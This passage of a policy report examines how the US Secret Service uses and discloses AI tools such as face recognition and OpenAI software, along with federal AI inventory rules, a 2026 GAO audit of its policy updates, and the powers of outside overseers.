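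A reviewer from outside the threat-assessment unit could instead reread a random sample of high-ranked cases on behalf of subjects who don't know their cases exist. If she read 50 a month and found that ten of the subjects had done nothing except insult a politician, the service would know it had a problem.

### What the public inventory leaves out

A January 2025 copy of DHS's *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2024) has 197 entries, only one of them for the Secret Service. The FBI listed 19 uses for 2024 and 50 for 2025, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The FBI is much larger, but one entry still seems low for a service that had already bought OpenAI's software and was searching other agencies' face-recognition systems.

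An agency may have few or no entries for innocent reasons. The inventory left out national security systems, most research, and unmodified commercial products used for routine work. A face-recognition system that belongs to another agency might be listed under that agency's name. DHS (2024) explained that it had merged very similar uses into single entries to avoid flooding the inventory, so one entry can stand for several tools. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how much AI an agency uses.

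The July 2026 edition includes more about safeguards, but it also has gaps. Customs and Border Protection decided that an identity app for travellers was no longer high-impact, gave no reason and deleted what it had written about managing the risks. Bowman told FedScoop that when the department lowers its view of a risk, "the file gets thinner". The department moved one tool the other way, to high-impact status. The edition also shows that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews for about a year, although the previous edition had described it as not yet deployed.

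OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) limits what agencies may keep from the public about their uses of AI. An agency can withhold a use if publishing it would conflict with the law or government-wide policy, such as when a Freedom of Information Act exemption applies. If only some details are sensitive, it has to publish the rest. It can't withhold a use merely because the public never deals with the system, or to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or embarrassment. OMB still receives the withheld entries. If a withheld use has a waiver, the agency has to publish the number of safeguards it has waived, though not the name of the system.

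The same guidance lets agencies report some common uses by ticking them on a shared list, including summarising long reports and searching an agency's own information with a "knowledge retrieval system". South Korea's presidential guard has a chatbot that searches decades of protective files. An American equivalent might be disclosed to the public only as a tick on that list. It would need its own entry only if officials decided it was high-impact.

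### The unexplained purchase

A Freedom of Information Act request by 404 Media revealed the Secret Service's $50,000 purchase of Microsoft and OpenAI cloud services. The request produced an internal memorandum from September 2023 that recorded the requirement for the services. The agency declined to explain their use, saying that it does not discuss the methods behind its "operations".

This may have been harmless. Staff could have used the software to draft letters or write code, in which case the service might not have had to list it. They could also have used it to summarise threat files, which would raise the problems with omitted facts and deference to machines. Because of the refusal, outsiders cannot tell how staff used it. The service refused before OMB issued its 2025 guidance, so it did not break that guidance.

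The price of the purchase is a poor guide to its importance. The service's budget for fiscal 2025 was $3.4 billion, 68,000 times the purchase price. An auditor who looked for the largest contracts would miss this one, even though a language model on a cheap subscription can process thousands of files.

Protective services have good reasons for secrecy. If a service announced that its software flags posts that name a protectee, a date and a place, a careful attacker would leave out the date. If it named a supplier, hackers would know which company to break into. Harmless facts can also be dangerous in combination. Published upgrade and travel schedules might together reveal when a site would be without its usual software. FedScoop's *Chris Kraft is now acting Secret Service chief information officer* says the Secret Service's mission makes it quieter about its technology than other agencies.

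These reasons justify hiding details much better than they justify hiding a system's purpose. The service could say in an entry that a language model summarises investigative files, that the files contain personal information and that an agent reads the original before acting, while keeping the prompts, sources and thresholds secret. An assassin would learn almost nothing from this, because he would probably assume that a large agency uses such software. The columnist who insulted the president would learn that software might be reading her file, and a lawmaker would know what to ask about.

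Other law-enforcement agencies have made this kind of compromise. The Department of Justice (2025) said that it withheld some sensitive information from its inventory but leaned towards releasing part of an entry rather than withholding all of it.

### The 2026 audit

GAO's *Secret Service* (2026) is the most recent detailed outside examination of how the service learns from its mistakes. Two members of the House Homeland Security Committee requested it, and the work ran from June 2025 to September 2026. The auditors collected the service's forms on security incidents from fiscal years 2015 to 2025 and checked whether each incident had led to a change in protection policy. They also checked the dates on 22 policies against the service's rule that each be reviewed within four years, and interviewed officials from ten organisations with an interest in protection.

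The service had counted 84 incidents, most commonly unlawful entries, suspicious vehicles and disruptions such as a blocked motorcade. It couldn't find the forms for four of them. It later found three but couldn't explain the loss of the fourth, so GAO left that incident out and used the other 83.

The service updated its policies after 25 of the 83, or 30 per cent. The forms record only whether it made a change within seven days, so the figure may miss later updates. Officials also said that some incidents had revealed no weakness and had harmed nobody. GAO's main criticism was that the service did not have to record why it had left a policy unchanged, so nobody could later tell whether it had decided against a change or failed to consider one.

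The Secret Service did not write a policy on civilian drones after any of three drone incidents between 2015 and 2021. In December 2015 a drone accidentally touched President Obama's motorcade in Hawaii. In May 2016 someone flew one about 200 feet above a Bernie Sanders rally in California. In January 2021 Secret Service staff saw several drones at the presidential inauguration and did not immediately realise that they belonged to Customs and Border Protection. The service responded to that incident by clarifying who was in charge of drone countermeasures. In July 2024 Thomas Crooks flew a drone over the crowd in Butler for about 11 minutes before he shot at Donald Trump.

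GAO argues that written reasons could have helped the service notice the trend. This is plausible, because almost five years passed between the second incident and the third, and by then the people who decided against a change in 2016 may well have moved to other posts. But it is much less certain that better records would have prevented the failure in Butler, where a cable was broken and the operator had hardly any training. They would have helped there only if they had led to a policy that required a working backup or a trained operator.

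The Los Angeles Times' *Report finds holes and delays in how Secret Service updates its protection policy* quotes Nathan Tranquilli, who directed the audit, calling the drone incidents a "compelling example". He said that an agency with a "zero-fail mission" had to choose where to focus its efforts, and that some updates had not been a priority.

Eight of the 22 policies were overdue in July 2026. The policy on site security was two months late, while the one on the vice president's foreign trips, which dated from July 2001, was 21 years late. Officials told GAO that they couldn't always find people to do the updates. The service's total budget had risen by about 82 per cent over the period, before adjusting for inflation, so a shortage of money can't be the whole explanation.

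The Secret Service's 1991 agreement with the State Department's protective division was the most outdated. Both sides are supposed to review it every year, but they have never updated it. It still places the Secret Service in the Treasury, which the service left in 2003, and it does not mention drones. Secret Service officials told the auditors that it didn't need updating. State Department officials said working under a 1991 agreement was unacceptable, but when they considered revising it in 2022, they never contacted the Secret Service. The two departments have now agreed to review it.

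GAO did not look at AI, but its findings suggest a problem for AI tools. The service's incident forms cover events that interrupt its normal protective work. If a camera wrongly matches a tourist to the watch list and an officer turns her away, the mistake would probably go unrecorded because it did not interrupt that work. The service could then fail to notice that most such mistakes involved the same camera or ethnic group. It would need a separate record of software errors, with a written reason whenever it decides to change nothing in response to one.

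### What outside overseers can see and stop

No single overseer can see everything, order a change and act in time. The table sets out the position in the United States.

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB | AI inventories, including entries withheld from the public, and waivers | Direct agencies to stop using AI that lacks safeguards | Yearly, and within 30 days of a waiver |
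| Congress | Testimony and documents it obtains, but little about confidential spending | Set conditions on money, change the law or let powers expire | Before a programme starts, or long after |
| GAO | Records and interviews | Recommend changes | After the event |
| Inspector general | Internal records, sometimes after a long delay | Recommend changes | Usually after the event |
| Courts | Warrant applications and the cases people bring | Refuse a warrant or block a measure | Before a search that needs a warrant, otherwise after someone sues |
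| Privacy and civil-rights offices | Plans that agencies send them | Object, or decline to approve a privacy assessment | Before deployment, if the agency follows the rules |

OMB has the widest view of the government's AI, but it works for the president. It would be unlikely to stop a president who wanted to use Helix against his critics.

Congress can get information by attaching conditions to funding. After the shooting in Butler, it gave the Secret Service an extra $231 million on condition that the service hand over information lawmakers had requested about the attack. The money equalled nearly 7 per cent of a year's budget, so the service had a strong reason to comply. Congress could likewise make funding for AI conditional on the service providing a confidential list of every AI system it uses on people outside government.

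Lawmakers can also learn about plans early if they ask. In July 2019 Joseph Di Pietro, then the service's chief technology officer, told Congress that face recognition might alert staff when someone in the service's records approached a protected site. Biometric Update reports that the service had been considering the idea since 2014. Helix now does much the same thing, so Congress had several years to write rules for it.

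Privacy assessments are supposed to give the public similar notice, but they describe an agency's present intentions and don't bind it for long. In its 2024 assessment, the service's investigations office said it could not analyse live video and would not buy any device to do so. Two years later the service disclosed Helix. The two statements may be consistent, because the assessment covered investigations and Helix is for protection, but someone who had read only the assessment would not have expected Helix.

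Agencies have had no duty to consult the department's civil-rights office about new monitoring technology, and GAO found that the office's level of review had varied as a result. GAO recommended procedures for assessing whether the technology is biased. The privacy office has more formal power, but the inspector general found that it had not enforced its own policies on location data.

GAO and the inspector general can examine the Secret Service closely but can't make it change. In July 2025, after reviewing the Butler shooting, GAO made eight recommendations. A year later the service had fully carried out three, partly carried out four, and not started on the last. That is a respectable record for advice the service could have ignored, but an auditor who found a dangerous AI system might be unable to stop the service from using it.

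Courts can act much faster when someone asks them to. A California judge blocked the government's measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. But Anthropic knew what the government had done to it and could afford lawyers. An officer who turns someone away after a camera alert may tell her only that she can't come in. Unless the officer has to tell her that software flagged her, she may never learn that she has something to challenge.

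These bodies are unlikely to be watching when misuse happens. If an official orders the guards to lock out investigators, an audit a year later comes too late to let them in. Outside oversight works mainly by setting limits beforehand and by making officials expect that someone will examine their decisions later. South Korea's presidential guard sought an external auditor after its blockade, which would do more to create that expectation than to set limits.

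Auditors are also well placed to settle the questions raised in autumn 2026 about the Secret Service's drone purchases. Any suggestion that Matthew Quinn's former job with the interceptor's maker influenced what the service bought is unconfirmed, and he denies any conflict of interest. An auditor could check when the service chose the interceptor, whether other companies competed and whether Quinn took part in the decision. If the service chose it before he returned in May 2025, the concern about a conflict of interest would be much weaker.

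The two lawmakers who requested the 2026 audit were ranking members, the senior members from the party that does not control the House. So the minority party can start an audit that the majority may not want. The same two lawmakers could ask GAO to audit the service's AI. The auditors could check each tool on the list against the safeguards in M-25-21 and ask to see the test results, starting with the $50,000 of OpenAI software.
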